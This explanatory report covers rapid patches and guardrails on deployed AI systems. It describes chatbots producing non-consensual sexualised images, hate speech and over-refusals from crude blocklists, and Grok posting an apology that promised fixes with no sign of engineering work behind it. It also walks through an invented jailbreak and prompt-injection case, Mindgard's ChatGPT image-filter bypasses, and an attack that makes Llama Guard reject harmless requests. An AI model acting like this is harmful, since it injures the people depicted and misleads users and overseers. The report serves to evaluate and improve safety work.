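# Rapid Patches and Guardrails on Deployed AI Systems: How They Are Tested and Whether They Improve Safety

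## What is a rapid patch, and what does it change?

A rapid patch is a change that an operator makes to a deployed AI system within hours or days to stop a known failure. The operator is whoever runs the system for its users, such as the company behind a chatbot or a bank that has built an assistant on another company's model. The patch may add an instruction or a filter, train the model further, or switch off a feature. Operators often release a patch before validating it, that is, before gathering evidence that it works beyond the reported cases and does no serious harm elsewhere.

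Suppose an online shop has an AI assistant on its website. Customers sign in and ask it where their parcels are. One evening a customer tells it that she is collecting a parcel for her neighbour at 14 Mill Lane and asks what is in it. The assistant replies with the neighbour's name, phone number and last three orders. She posts a screenshot, and other people try the same thing with other addresses and find that it works. By ten o'clock the shop's engineers are on a call deciding what to change before morning.

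The case is invented but ordinary. SC Media reported that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, ranks the disclosure of sensitive information second in its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners' worry about this risk closely matches the evidence from real incidents.

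### The path of a request

The customer's message passes through several pieces of software, including the language model, before an answer comes back. An input filter checks the message first. The application then places it after the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions (for example, "You are the shop's assistant. Help customers with their orders."). The model generates text one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. If the question requires order data, the model generates a request to a tool, here a program that looks up orders, and the application adds the returned records to the text the model reads. An output filter checks the finished reply. Outside this sequence, the shop's account software tracks who has signed in and how many messages they have sent.

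The engineers could step in at any of these points. They could have the input filter block messages that mention a neighbour, or add "Never discuss another customer's order" to the system prompt. They could retrain the model or go back to an earlier version. They could switch off the lookup tool, or strip names and phone numbers from the records before the model sees them. They could have the output filter block any reply containing an address other than the customer's own. A limit of ten lookups an hour wouldn't fix the flaw, but it would slow down anyone using it to collect addresses.

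Several of these controls are guardrails, which are placed around the model to block or alter what goes in or comes out. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the documentation for a widely used software library, lists guardrails for user input, retrieved documents, the course of the dialogue, tool calls and output, and describes input and output guardrails as the most common. An instruction in the system prompt, by contrast, works only to the extent that the model follows it.

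The assistant could probably see the neighbour's orders because its tool connected to the order database through a privileged account with access to every customer's records. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* includes this kind of fault among its examples and recommends that the downstream system, here the order database, check each request against the rights of the person who made it. That would be an engineering fix, a change that removes the condition that made the failure possible or limits the damage even when the model is fooled. According to OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, operators must not leave authorisation to the model, through the system prompt or otherwise.

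The story about the neighbour is a jailbreak, an input from a user that gets a model to produce what it should refuse, whether or not the customer meant it as one. A prompt injection comes from other text the model reads, such as a product description. A dishonest seller might hide a line there telling the assistant to add the last buyer's address to its reply. When a shopper asks about the product, the tool fetches the description, and the model may follow the hidden instruction. A filter on the shopper's message would miss the attack because the shopper typed nothing wrong.

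### The kinds of patch

The times below are rough, and they assume an operator that already has the machinery in place.

| Patch | On the shop's assistant | Time to release | How to undo it | Other behaviour it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked word or name | Block messages containing "neighbour" | Minutes | Delete the entry | Every message with that word, whatever its purpose |
| Edited system prompt | Add "Never discuss another customer's order" | Minutes to hours | Restore the old text | Potentially every answer |
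| New or retrained filter | Flag requests for other people's data | Hours to days; minutes for a new threshold | Switch it off or restore the old version | Any message or reply that passes through it |
| Adjusted internal activations | Push the model towards refusal as it processes such a request | Hours to days, with access to the model's internals | Remove the adjustment | Potentially every answer if always on; fewer if only certain inputs trigger it |
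| Further training | Train on examples of refusing such requests | Hours for a small add-on; weeks or more for a new version | Detach the add-on or restore the old model | Potentially every answer, in ways that are hard to predict |
| Disabled feature | Switch off order lookup | Minutes, if a switch exists | Switch it on again | Everything that depends on the feature |
| Rollback | Return to last month's version | Minutes to a day or more | Release the newer version again | Everything that has changed since, good and bad |

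Blocking a word is quick because nobody has to train or rebuild anything. Microsoft tells users of its content-filtering service that a new term usually takes effect within five minutes. But the method is crude. The shop's new entry would block "Did you leave my parcel with a neighbour?", which must be one of the most common questions a delivery assistant gets. Refusing or blocking a harmless request is called over-refusal. This case is also a regression, because the question worked before the word was blocked.

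An incident in April 2025 showed how two of these patches differ in speed. An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, had made it flatter users and encourage their impulsive ideas. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce the harm and began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems, which even a return to a known version can cause. A rollback would probably not help the shop, because its assistant likely had the same privileged account last month.

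Further training varies most in speed. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small patch for a seven-billion-parameter model that took 1.7 hours to train. The patch consists of 50 learned vectors placed before every input, and it doesn't change the model itself. Large companies take longer to revise their own models. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models often used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a training reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool. Gizmodo's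 *'Never Talk About Goblins'* lists the creatures that the instruction forbids, including raccoons and pigeons. Users can remove the instruction with a short command. It was the only one of these measures that could work on a model already in training, but it did not remove the learned habit.

### Three questions about a patch

By midnight the shop has added its sentence to the system prompt. An engineer pastes in the message from the screenshot, the assistant declines to answer, and someone writes "fixed" in the incident log. "Fixed" could mean three things. The first is that the patch stops the reported case, which is all the engineer has checked. The second is that it stops every case of that kind, including the same request in Spanish, with a typo, from someone claiming to be the courier, or with an order number in place of the address. The third is that the system is now safer overall,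 and to establish that, the shop would also have to count whatever the patch broke.

A patch can block the original jailbreak but miss variants of it or refuse harmless requests, so a test has to measure each of these separately. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) collects 400 jailbreaks that had worked on one of eight openly available models and generates 29 similar prompts for each. Nineteen keep the harmful purpose but are paraphrased, translated, or altered in punctuation, capitalization or spelling. The other ten are harmless. Five keep the form of the original request but give it an innocent aim, and five reuse its alarming words in an innocent question. A good patch makes the model refuse the original and its nineteen harmful variants but still answer the ten harmless prompts.

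In the shop example, a harmless prompt with the same form might be "I'm collecting my own parcel from 14 Mill Lane, what is in it?" A harmless prompt with the same words might be "Can a neighbour sign for my parcel?" Broad measures can miss damage to how a model handles prompts like these. Canesse and colleagues found patched models that kept almost the same score on a general multiple-choice exam while refusing many of the similar harmless prompts.

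Testers usually measure a patch's effect on the class of cases by the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden result. If they write 200 different requests for strangers' orders, and 60 succeed before the patch and 6 after it, the rate falls from 30% to 3%. This is a large improvement, but a thief using a script to automate requests will still find the six that work. A lower rate also doesn't show by itself that the system is safer, because an assistant that refused every message would score 0%.

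Test prompts cannot capture all of a patch's effects on safety. If the assistant stops answering questions about parcels left next door, customers will ring the call centre, and whether the patch has made anyone safer will depend on whether the clerk reads out the neighbour's details.

### Why nobody can check a model line by line

The shop could have repaired the lookup tool instead, perhaps with a single condition that returns an order only if its customer number matches the signed-in account. A programmer can read that line and tell what it will do for every customer, however the question is worded, because the wording never reaches it. Ordinary programs also go wrong, and large ones are hard to read, but someone can find the faulty line. A language model has no line of code about orders. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and the instruction "Never discuss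 another customer's order" is just more text that the model processes using those numbers.

The same message can also get different answers. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, and the software usually draws one at random, with odds that depend on the scores and on a setting known as the temperature. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the standard formula, where z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature:

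P(i, T) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

If the reply to the neighbour message could begin only with "Sorry" or "Sure", and "Sorry" scored two points higher, "Sure" would still come up about 12% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 2% of the time at 0.5. An engineer who tries the message once will most likely see a refusal and stop testing. Even twenty trials can miss a leak that survives in 5% of runs, because all twenty will be clean more than a third of the time.

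Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the top-scoring token, removes most of this variation, though some models still give different outputs. The scores shift slightly between identical requests because providers process each request in a batch with other people's and on whichever chip is free. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these shifts on several kinds of chip. They were negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, which is probably the range that matters when a model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes complies.

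The attack success rate is therefore less reliable than it looks. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied four known jailbreaking methods, using a second model to judge whether each response was harmful, as is usual in the field. They first counted a jailbreak as successful after one harmful verdict, then only after ten in a row. The measured rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, though the attacks were the same. The fall disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so the judge's inconsistency caused it. Success rates from before and after a patch are hard to compare unless the tester scored both in the same way.

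A single instruction can also affect behavior it doesn't mention. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line that the company added to its coding assistant's system prompt in April 2026 to make it less wordy. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more. Anthropic released it on 16 April after several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions, but in combination with other prompt changes it made the assistant's code worse. Engineers discovered this by removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of tests than before. One test showed a 3% drop, and they took the line out on 20 April. Removing lines in this way is about the best way available to find out what each one does, but it can only reveal effects that the chosen tests measure.

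The text of a system prompt is not enough to show what caused a model's behavior, either. After GPT-4o became overly flattering, Willison (2025), a software developer, published a comparison of its system prompt before and after the first fix. The old version told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences, and an OpenAI employee had said that the prompt was at fault. Three days later, OpenAI gave a fuller account that attributed the problem to training, where several changes that had each looked beneficial may together have caused it.

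The shop's new sentence will also appear above every conversation. A man might ask whether the scarf he ordered for his sister has arrived, when the parcel has her name on it. The engineers cannot tell from the sentence whether the assistant will treat this as another customer's order, so they will have to test it by asking the question more than once.

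## Do quick patches stop the failure they were written for?

When a large company announces that it has fixed a chatbot, outsiders have to take its word or try the product again. In January 2026, an unusual number of people retried Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Grok has its own app and website, and it also answers on Musk's social network X, where anyone can send a request to the @grok account and the replies are public.

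### The Grok image curbs

In late December 2025, X gave users a button for editing images with Grok. People began replying to photographs of women, and some of children, with requests to put them in bikinis or take their clothes off, and Grok posted the results. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Reuters journalists counted 102 attempts to get bikini pictures in ten minutes on 2 January. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that at least 41% most likely contained sexualised imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a statistical model to estimate a share of 65%, which included sexualised images of men and children.

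The prompts were simple and direct, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics. No jailbreak was needed, so xAI's first job was to make Grok refuse plain requests, which ought to be easier than stopping people who disguise their requests.

The first admission came from the Grok account, which by 3 January had posted that it had "identified lapses in safeguards" and was urgently fixing them. It is unclear whether the post reflected any work by xAI's engineers, because a language model can generate a promise of repairs when none are under way. *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that Grok had generated an earlier apology, for a picture of two young girls, because a user asked it to, while xAI kept silent for days.

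On 9 January Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. The standalone app still generated images for free, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). AI Forensics found that verified users generated 22% of Grok's images on X before the change and virtually all of them afterward. The subscription requirement reduced the number of people who could misuse the feature and made them less anonymous, but paying users could still ask for the same images.

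The wider curbs came on 14 January and covered Grok on X. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes the announcement by X's safety team, which said X had taken "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users. X would also block a user from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear if the user was in a place where such images are illegal.

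A further round of changes got less notice. According to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images*, xAI later told a court in the Netherlands that it had strengthened the safeguards again on 20 January. It said its measures covered both the chatbot at grok.com and Grok on X, but it was less clear whether they covered the standalone app.

### The retests

AI Forensics collected 20,000 images that the public @grok account posted between 25 December and 1 January, before the patches, and found that 53% showed people in what it called minimal attire. By 13–14 January, after the patches, the share was below 10%. This drop is the best evidence that the patches had some effect.

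It is less clear which patch caused the fall. The later sample ends on the day X announced the wider curbs, so the subscription rule or earlier, unannounced changes to X's filters probably explain more of the fall than those curbs do. The people making requests had also changed, since nearly all were now paying customers.

AI Forensics found that Grok Imagine, xAI's separate tool for images and video, was producing full nudity and sexual acts, far more explicit than anything the public @grok account had posted. The group analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January, and the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. Some of the people depicted appeared to be minors, and AI Forensics reported that material to the French authorities. The conversations show that Grok could still produce such content five days after the announcement, but unless they were a random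 sample, they don't show how common such use was among all of Grok's users. Desmarais reported in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that users could avoid the limits on X by going to Grok's website or to Grok Imagine. When Euronews, which published the article, tried its own prompt on 20 January, Grok refused it with a message that xAI had blocked such images.

Reuters ran the most careful of the retests and reported it on 3 February in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, uploaded photographs of themselves and each other fully clothed and asked Grok to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They made up a story for each request, saying the person was a friend, a colleague or a stranger who had not agreed to it. Sometimes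 they added that the person was shy or had survived abuse.

The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporter had warned that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had said the images would be used to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts, though its public account had by then stopped producing such images in large numbers. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every identical or near-identical request.

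One image would have been enough to prove that the failure persisted after the patch, and Reuters got images from 74 prompts. The test can't show how much Grok improved, because nobody ran the same prompts before the curbs. The 82% success rate also doesn't show what an ordinary user would have encountered, because it comes from only 55 requests, which the reporters wrote to make the lack of consent obvious. They never asked for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the test doesn't show whether Grok's filters for those had held.

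The share of prompts that worked fell from 82% in the first batch to 67% in the second. xAI's changes of 20 January came between the two batches, as did Reuters' first questions to the company. But if nothing had changed, a gap this wide would still appear by chance about one time in ten, or slightly more often. Reuters asked X and xAI what they had altered, got no answer, and could not determine whether the lower rate came from a new model, a new policy or chance. Even if the changes of 20 January did help, two thirds of the prompts still worked afterwards.

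Across both batches, 24 prompts failed to produce a sexualised image of the person, but Grok replied that the request was inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In the others, it returned nothing, a generic error, or a picture of a different, apparently AI-generated person. Some of these results may have come from a filter and others from an ordinary fault, so it is hard to tell how many were refusals.

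### What regulators and a court made of the patches

Several authorities responded to the announcement before Reuters published its test. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom (2026), called the measures "a welcome development" on 15 January but continued the investigation it had begun three days earlier. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). But it saw no need for immediate action because X had repeatedly tried to readjust its filters, according to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*.

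The January safeguards did not satisfy a Dutch court, where Offlimits, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, had sued X and xAI. The company's lawyers cited the safeguards and argued that it could not stop all abuse of its tools and should not be penalised for the acts of malicious users. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI-generated undressing images* (2026) reported that a courtroom demonstration on 9 March showed Grok could still undress people in photographs without their consent. No company can stop all abuse, but the Reuters prompts were very plain requests, and three competitors had refused them.

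The court ruled against the companies on 26 March. It cited "justified doubt" about whether the measures worked, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and banned the use of Grok to undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform for as long as people could use it to make illegal images, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €10 million. The companies had to confirm in writing how they had complied. The Record's *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines* reported that the judge accepted that X had done some work on the problem but found it unclear whether the changes were working. Offlimits therefore had to raise a serious doubt about the patch, which the companies then had to answer, but did not have to prove that the patch had failed.

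The two larger investigations are still open. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* says Ofcom planned the audit for February and March, with its researchers testing X and Grok from Ofcom's own accounts and devices. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and began deciding whether X had met them, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), but it had reached no finding. The Commission had not concluded its case by 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, called the investigation a stress test for the law.

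### ChatGPT's images and the firm Mindgard

ChatGPT refused every request from the Reuters reporters, but more persistent testers got past its guardrails. On 1 January 2026, Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, found that it could bypass them to make sexualised images of real and fictitious people. It told OpenAI on 28 January and went public on 19 February, according to the timeline in its *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem. Mindgard then altered the same prompt and still got images that worried it, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026).

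In May Mindgard reported another jailbreak, which produced graphic violent and sexual pictures. OpenAI apparently did not reply to the firm, but it told the BBC that it had since added safeguards to block such requests. The researchers said that slightly altered prompts still got through. Both statements appear in TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026), which summarised the BBC's report on 19 June. In July Mindgard was still waiting for what it considered a satisfactory fix. In *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, it guessed that OpenAI had put "a pretty simple classifier", a program that sorts inputs into allowed and forbidden, on top of the model.

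Mindgard sells this kind of testing and says in the same post that organisations need it, so it benefits commercially when a patch fails. The post also doesn't say how many attempts Mindgard made or how many succeeded, which makes its evidence weaker than Reuters', even though its researchers are more expert. These problems don't make the finding wrong, and OpenAI's February fix had already drawn the same objection.

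The number of attempts matters because a jailbreak that works only occasionally will fail for most people who try it a few times. Mindgard told xAI on 12 June that the prompt also worked on Grok, and received an automated reply. A month later, it gave journalists the prompt and a video of it working that weekend. Grok repeatedly refused in the journalists' own tests, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Mindgard said that repeated attempts can eventually succeed, which could easily explain the different results.

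This variation also complicates Mindgard's claim about small changes. A tester who alters a few words and tries again also takes another random draw from the model. To show that the new wording caused the prompt to get past the filter, the tester would have to run the old wording just as many times and find that it kept failing.

### Why the patches fell short

Grok was a problem partly because the name covers several products. Vergnolle counts three variants. Each can have its own system prompt and filters, so a control that X adds to requests on its platform doesn't affect requests made in the Grok app. Anyone could count pictures on the @grok account, but outsiders found it much harder to see what people made in Grok Imagine.

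The law also gave the company a reason to start with X, where regulators could act. The EU's Digital Services Act applies to X as a very large platform but, as AI Forensics pointed out, did not cover Grok's own website and apps. Ofcom (2026) acknowledged on 3 February that Britain's Online Safety Act has limits in how it applies to AI chatbots. AI Forensics called the company's approach regulatory arbitrage, since the harmful capability stayed available on Grok's website and apps.

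A patch can also match the wording of a request and miss its intent. If Mindgard's guess about the classifier is right, OpenAI had trained a filter to recognise a particular prompt and close variants of it, and such a filter does not assess what the resulting picture will show. OpenAI's documentation describes text classifiers that check a request before an image is generated and a reasoning model that examines the image afterwards, according to Malwarebytes. The second check doesn't depend on the user's phrasing, so a change of wording alone should not defeat it. Mindgard's pictures got past both checks, which suggests that the weakness was not only in the text filter.

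Grok's failures in the Reuters test were nearly the opposite. The reporters stated their intent openly, and it made little difference. Whatever screened these requests either did not factor in consent or gave it too little weight, although consent was the whole issue.

The most basic mistake is to treat one example of a harm as the whole problem. In its announcement, X defined the problem by clothing and gave bikinis and underwear as examples, because that was what people had been posting. AI Forensics argues that the harm is wider, citing the case of an AI-generated image that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. A filter that detects bare skin would miss that image. It would also miss much of what the Reuters reporters requested, since a pose can humiliate someone in any outfit.

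The narrowest patch removes only the examples that were reported. In June 2026 WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, and xAI took down the links the magazine had uncovered, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Removing the links helps the women in those pictures but does nothing to prevent new ones.

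Defining the class properly takes staff, and xAI may not have had enough. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the product had tens of millions of users. A team that size can respond to the latest complaint but would struggle to anticipate later ones.

### A patch that seems to have held

While investigating X, Ofcom found a separate fault in the age gate on pornographic posts. Only accounts that have proved their user is 18 or over should be able to see these posts, but in certain circumstances other accounts could too. Ofcom told X, which immediately made changes so that the gate worked consistently. This was enough for Ofcom to set aside its whole inquiry into X's child-safety duties, as it explained in October in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

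This quick patch changed a platform that runs an AI system, not the AI itself. The gate checks a fact about the account, so a user can't change the result by rephrasing a request. It is much closer to the shop's one-line check on customer numbers than to a sentence in a system prompt. Ofcom has also made no finding that X complied, and may return to the question if new information comes to light.

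Among patches to the AI itself, the one on the @grok account came closest to success. The share of the account's images that showed people in minimal attire fell by more than four fifths in about two weeks, and Reuters confirmed at the end of January that the surge in such images had not returned. The patch largely worked if judged only by the public posts that had caused the outcry.

Other patches may have worked without anyone reporting it, because a journalist who retests a chatbot and gets only refusals rarely has a story. Axios published the refusals it got only because Mindgard had a video of the same prompt working.

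## How can a patch cause a new failure?

The sentence that the shop added to its system prompt may change how the model follows the rest of the text it reads. Anyone who learns a blocked word can set off the block on purpose. Users who know that a safeguard exists may also check the system's answers less carefully.

### New instructions meet old ones

In the best-documented case of interacting instructions, xAI released an update in July 2025 that changed the text Grok received, and Grok began praising Hitler on X. xAI said the change in behaviour was unintended. The update was not a safety patch or a response to any failure, but the case shows how sensitive a model can be to a few lines in its system prompt, where many rapid patches go.

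According to the copy of xAI's full statement on the site *groks instructies*, an update to software that runs before the model began adding retired instructions to Grok's prompt at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The model itself did not change. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning and switched off the @grok account's replies at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. By then, Grok had posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

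Most of the eleven lines added in the update look harmless, such as the instructions to leave out links, reply in the language of the post and admit when Grok was guessing. To find the cause, xAI used ablation, removing lines one by one, as Anthropic later did with its coding assistant's prompt. xAI blamed three lines. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was an instruction to understand a post's tone, context and language and "reflect that in your response". The third was an instruction to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

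Grok replies inside public threads, and some of those threads were full of hate speech. xAI said the line about tone led Grok to match the earlier posts in them when it should have answered responsibly or refused. A reviewer who read that line would probably have imagined a harmless use, such as answering a joke with a joke. The push to be engaging also led Grok to set aside what xAI called its core values. The rules against hateful content were still in place, but the model had to weigh them against new instructions that conflicted with them, and nothing in a system prompt guarantees which it will follow.

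Ablation can mislead when lines work together. If either of two lines is enough to cause a failure, removing just one won't stop it, so a tester who removes each in turn will wrongly conclude that both are harmless. If the failure needs both lines, removing either one stops it, and the tester may wrongly conclude that each line causes the failure by itself. Testers can distinguish these cases only by trying the lines in combination, and eleven lines have 2,048 possible combinations. xAI said it had run several ablations and experiments but didn't publish the results, so it is unclear whether any of the three lines could have caused the posts by itself.

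xAI's account also omits a change to Grok's public instructions. PolitiFact reports that xAI made the change over the 4 July weekend, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, dates it to Monday 7 July. The new text told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The second instruction resembles one of the lines xAI blamed, but that retired line had no condition about evidence. Grok may have been using both instructions for 16 hours.

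Quiroz-Gutierrez's article appeared almost nine hours after the update. In it, Lucas Hansen, a programmer and co-founder of the non-profit CivAI, said the public instructions had caused Grok's shift to the right. This was reasonable given what he could see, but the eleven added lines were apparently not in the published prompt, and they may have produced some of the replies people were complaining about by then.

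The timing supports xAI's explanation, since the worst posts came after the retired lines went live rather than right after the public change, but it doesn't rule out a combination of the two. After the antisemitic posts, xAI removed the permission to be politically incorrect from the prompt for Grok 3, the model then in use, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). But on 15 July it brought back a prompt with a similar permission, so it evidently didn't consider that line the main cause.

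KnowTechie reported a different objection from the historian Angus Johnston, who pointed to cases in which Grok had introduced the hateful content unprovoked. If he is right, mirroring the tone of a thread cannot explain all the posts. The line about not being afraid to offend, the public instructions, or something in the model's training might explain the rest.

#### What xAI had promised in May

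xAI had already had trouble with its prompt that spring. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone made an unauthorised change to it, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when nobody had asked. xAI said that whoever did it had got round the existing review of prompt changes, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). The company had blamed an unauthorised modification for an incident in February too.

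Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes three remedies that xAI promised. The company would stop employees from editing the prompt without review, publish its prompts on GitHub, and have a team watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed. Less than eight weeks later, the retired instructions reached Grok through a software update. Reviewing prompt edits would not necessarily catch this, because no one had to edit the prompt. The monitoring was of some use, but staff noticed the problem in the morning and Grok still ran until the middle of the afternoon.

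xAI also said that it tested new models together with Grok's system prompt, using simulated users who resembled the range of people on X. It didn't say whether the update of 7 July had gone through any such test. If the tests used the prompt as written, without the eleven lines, they covered a system that users never encountered.

After the failure, xAI deleted the lines, replayed the threads that had triggered it, and added monitoring and further checks before release. Replaying the threads could confirm only that the reported failure no longer occurred.

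#### The prompt edit of 15 July

A week later xAI edited the prompt again, this time as an ordinary rapid patch. It had just released a new model, Grok 4, which has no surname but searched the web when users asked for one. The searches found a viral meme about "MechaHitler", so material left online by the failure of 8 July caused another failure. Grok 4 also tended to look up Elon Musk's opinion when users asked what it thought about an issue.

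Willison (2025) found the changes in xAI's public files. One new line required Grok to base its answers on its "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another barred it from trusting or searching outside sources for questions about its own identity, behaviour or preferences. xAI later added "even when asked" to this second line, presumably because users could still make Grok search by asking.

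The patch could easily keep Grok from looking up information it needs to answer questions about its own behaviour. If a user asks why Grok praised Hitler the week before, the instruction tells the model not to look up the news reports that would answer the question. There is no sign that xAI tested for this side effect. The company had said a fix to the underlying model was coming, which suggests it saw the prompt edit as temporary.

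### A block that anyone can set off

Around the start of December 2024, ChatGPT users found that the name "David Mayer" ended their conversations. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same problem with the names of Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who studies the internet, and Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University. If any of these names appeared in a message, even partway through a conversation, ChatGPT returned an error and closed the chat. Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?*, first published by the New York Times, also listed Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and David Faber, a television news anchor.

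Two of the people on the list had known grievances against OpenAI. Hood took legal action against the company after ChatGPT falsely claimed that police had arrested him for bribery. Turley had complained publicly that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment allegation against him and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. Zittrain said he had never asked OpenAI to exclude him. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have known why Faber was on the list.

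OpenAI declined to discuss individual cases. It said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, and that a tool had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. Four Canadian privacy regulators published a much fuller explanation in May 2026, in the findings of a joint inquiry. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI blocklisted a person's details when it had confirmed that ChatGPT was producing false information about them and it could not correct the model. The findings don't discuss the five names, but this procedure fits the cases of Hood and Turley well.

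The regulators accepted that in some cases there may be no better option than blocking a name. No single entry in the model holds the false accusation against Hood, so nobody can correct it directly, and further training might make the model repeat it less often without ruling it out. Blocking Hood's name does stop the model from repeating the accusation.

The full report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada explains that the block filtered both input and output. This is why, in 404 Media's article, a user who asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left got the same error. The name wasn't in the message, so the input filter had nothing to match, but the model's reply would have contained it. Filtering both input and output made the block harder to evade by rephrasing than many of the patches to Grok. It also made the block so damaging, because both filters worked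 regardless of what the conversation was about.

A blocked name could end a chat even if the user hadn't typed it. A student might upload a reading list that included one of Zittrain's articles, or an employer might paste in the CV of a different David Mayer. The chat would end with an error message that didn't mention the name. Someone who wanted to stop ChatGPT from summarising a document could add a blocked name to it. According to TechRound, researchers demonstrated a version of this by embedding blocked names in images as hard-to-read text. The attacker needed no access to OpenAI's systems and only had to know one name on the list, which newspapers had by then published.

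The block also harmed the people it was supposed to protect. Turley told reporters that it was chilling for academics to be falsely accused and then "effectively erased by the program". Another David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023, had spent his last years unable to travel freely or receive some payments because a Chechen militant on a terrorist watch list had used his name as an alias. OpenAI wouldn't say whether the block had anything to do with him. But a watch list and a blocklist can both affect the wrong person when they match only on a name.

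OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer" within days, while the other names still caused errors. The Canadian regulators reported that the company can now block particular details about a public figure while ChatGPT still gives other accurate information about them. For instance, it could suppress the bribery story and still say that Hood was a mayor. A name in a document should therefore no longer need to end the whole conversation. The regulators called this targeted blocking a positive development. ChatGPT can also search the web for current information about someone who has asked for a correction.

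People can set off filters that use a trained model instead of a list of forbidden names, too. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, attacked Llama Guard 3, a freely available model from Meta that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. They started with a harmful prompt that the filter reliably blocked. A program then swapped and deleted small pieces of it, keeping versions that still caused a block but were shorter and looked less harmful. One result was "buffs bombkup deton it". Strings of about 30 characters made the filter reject more than 97% of harmless requests.

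This attack is harder to carry out than one that requires only a name. The attacker needs the filter's internal parameters, which anyone can download for Llama Guard, and a way to insert text into the victim's requests, such as a tampered template. The number therefore shows how badly the filter can fail under conditions that favor the attacker, but it is weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice.

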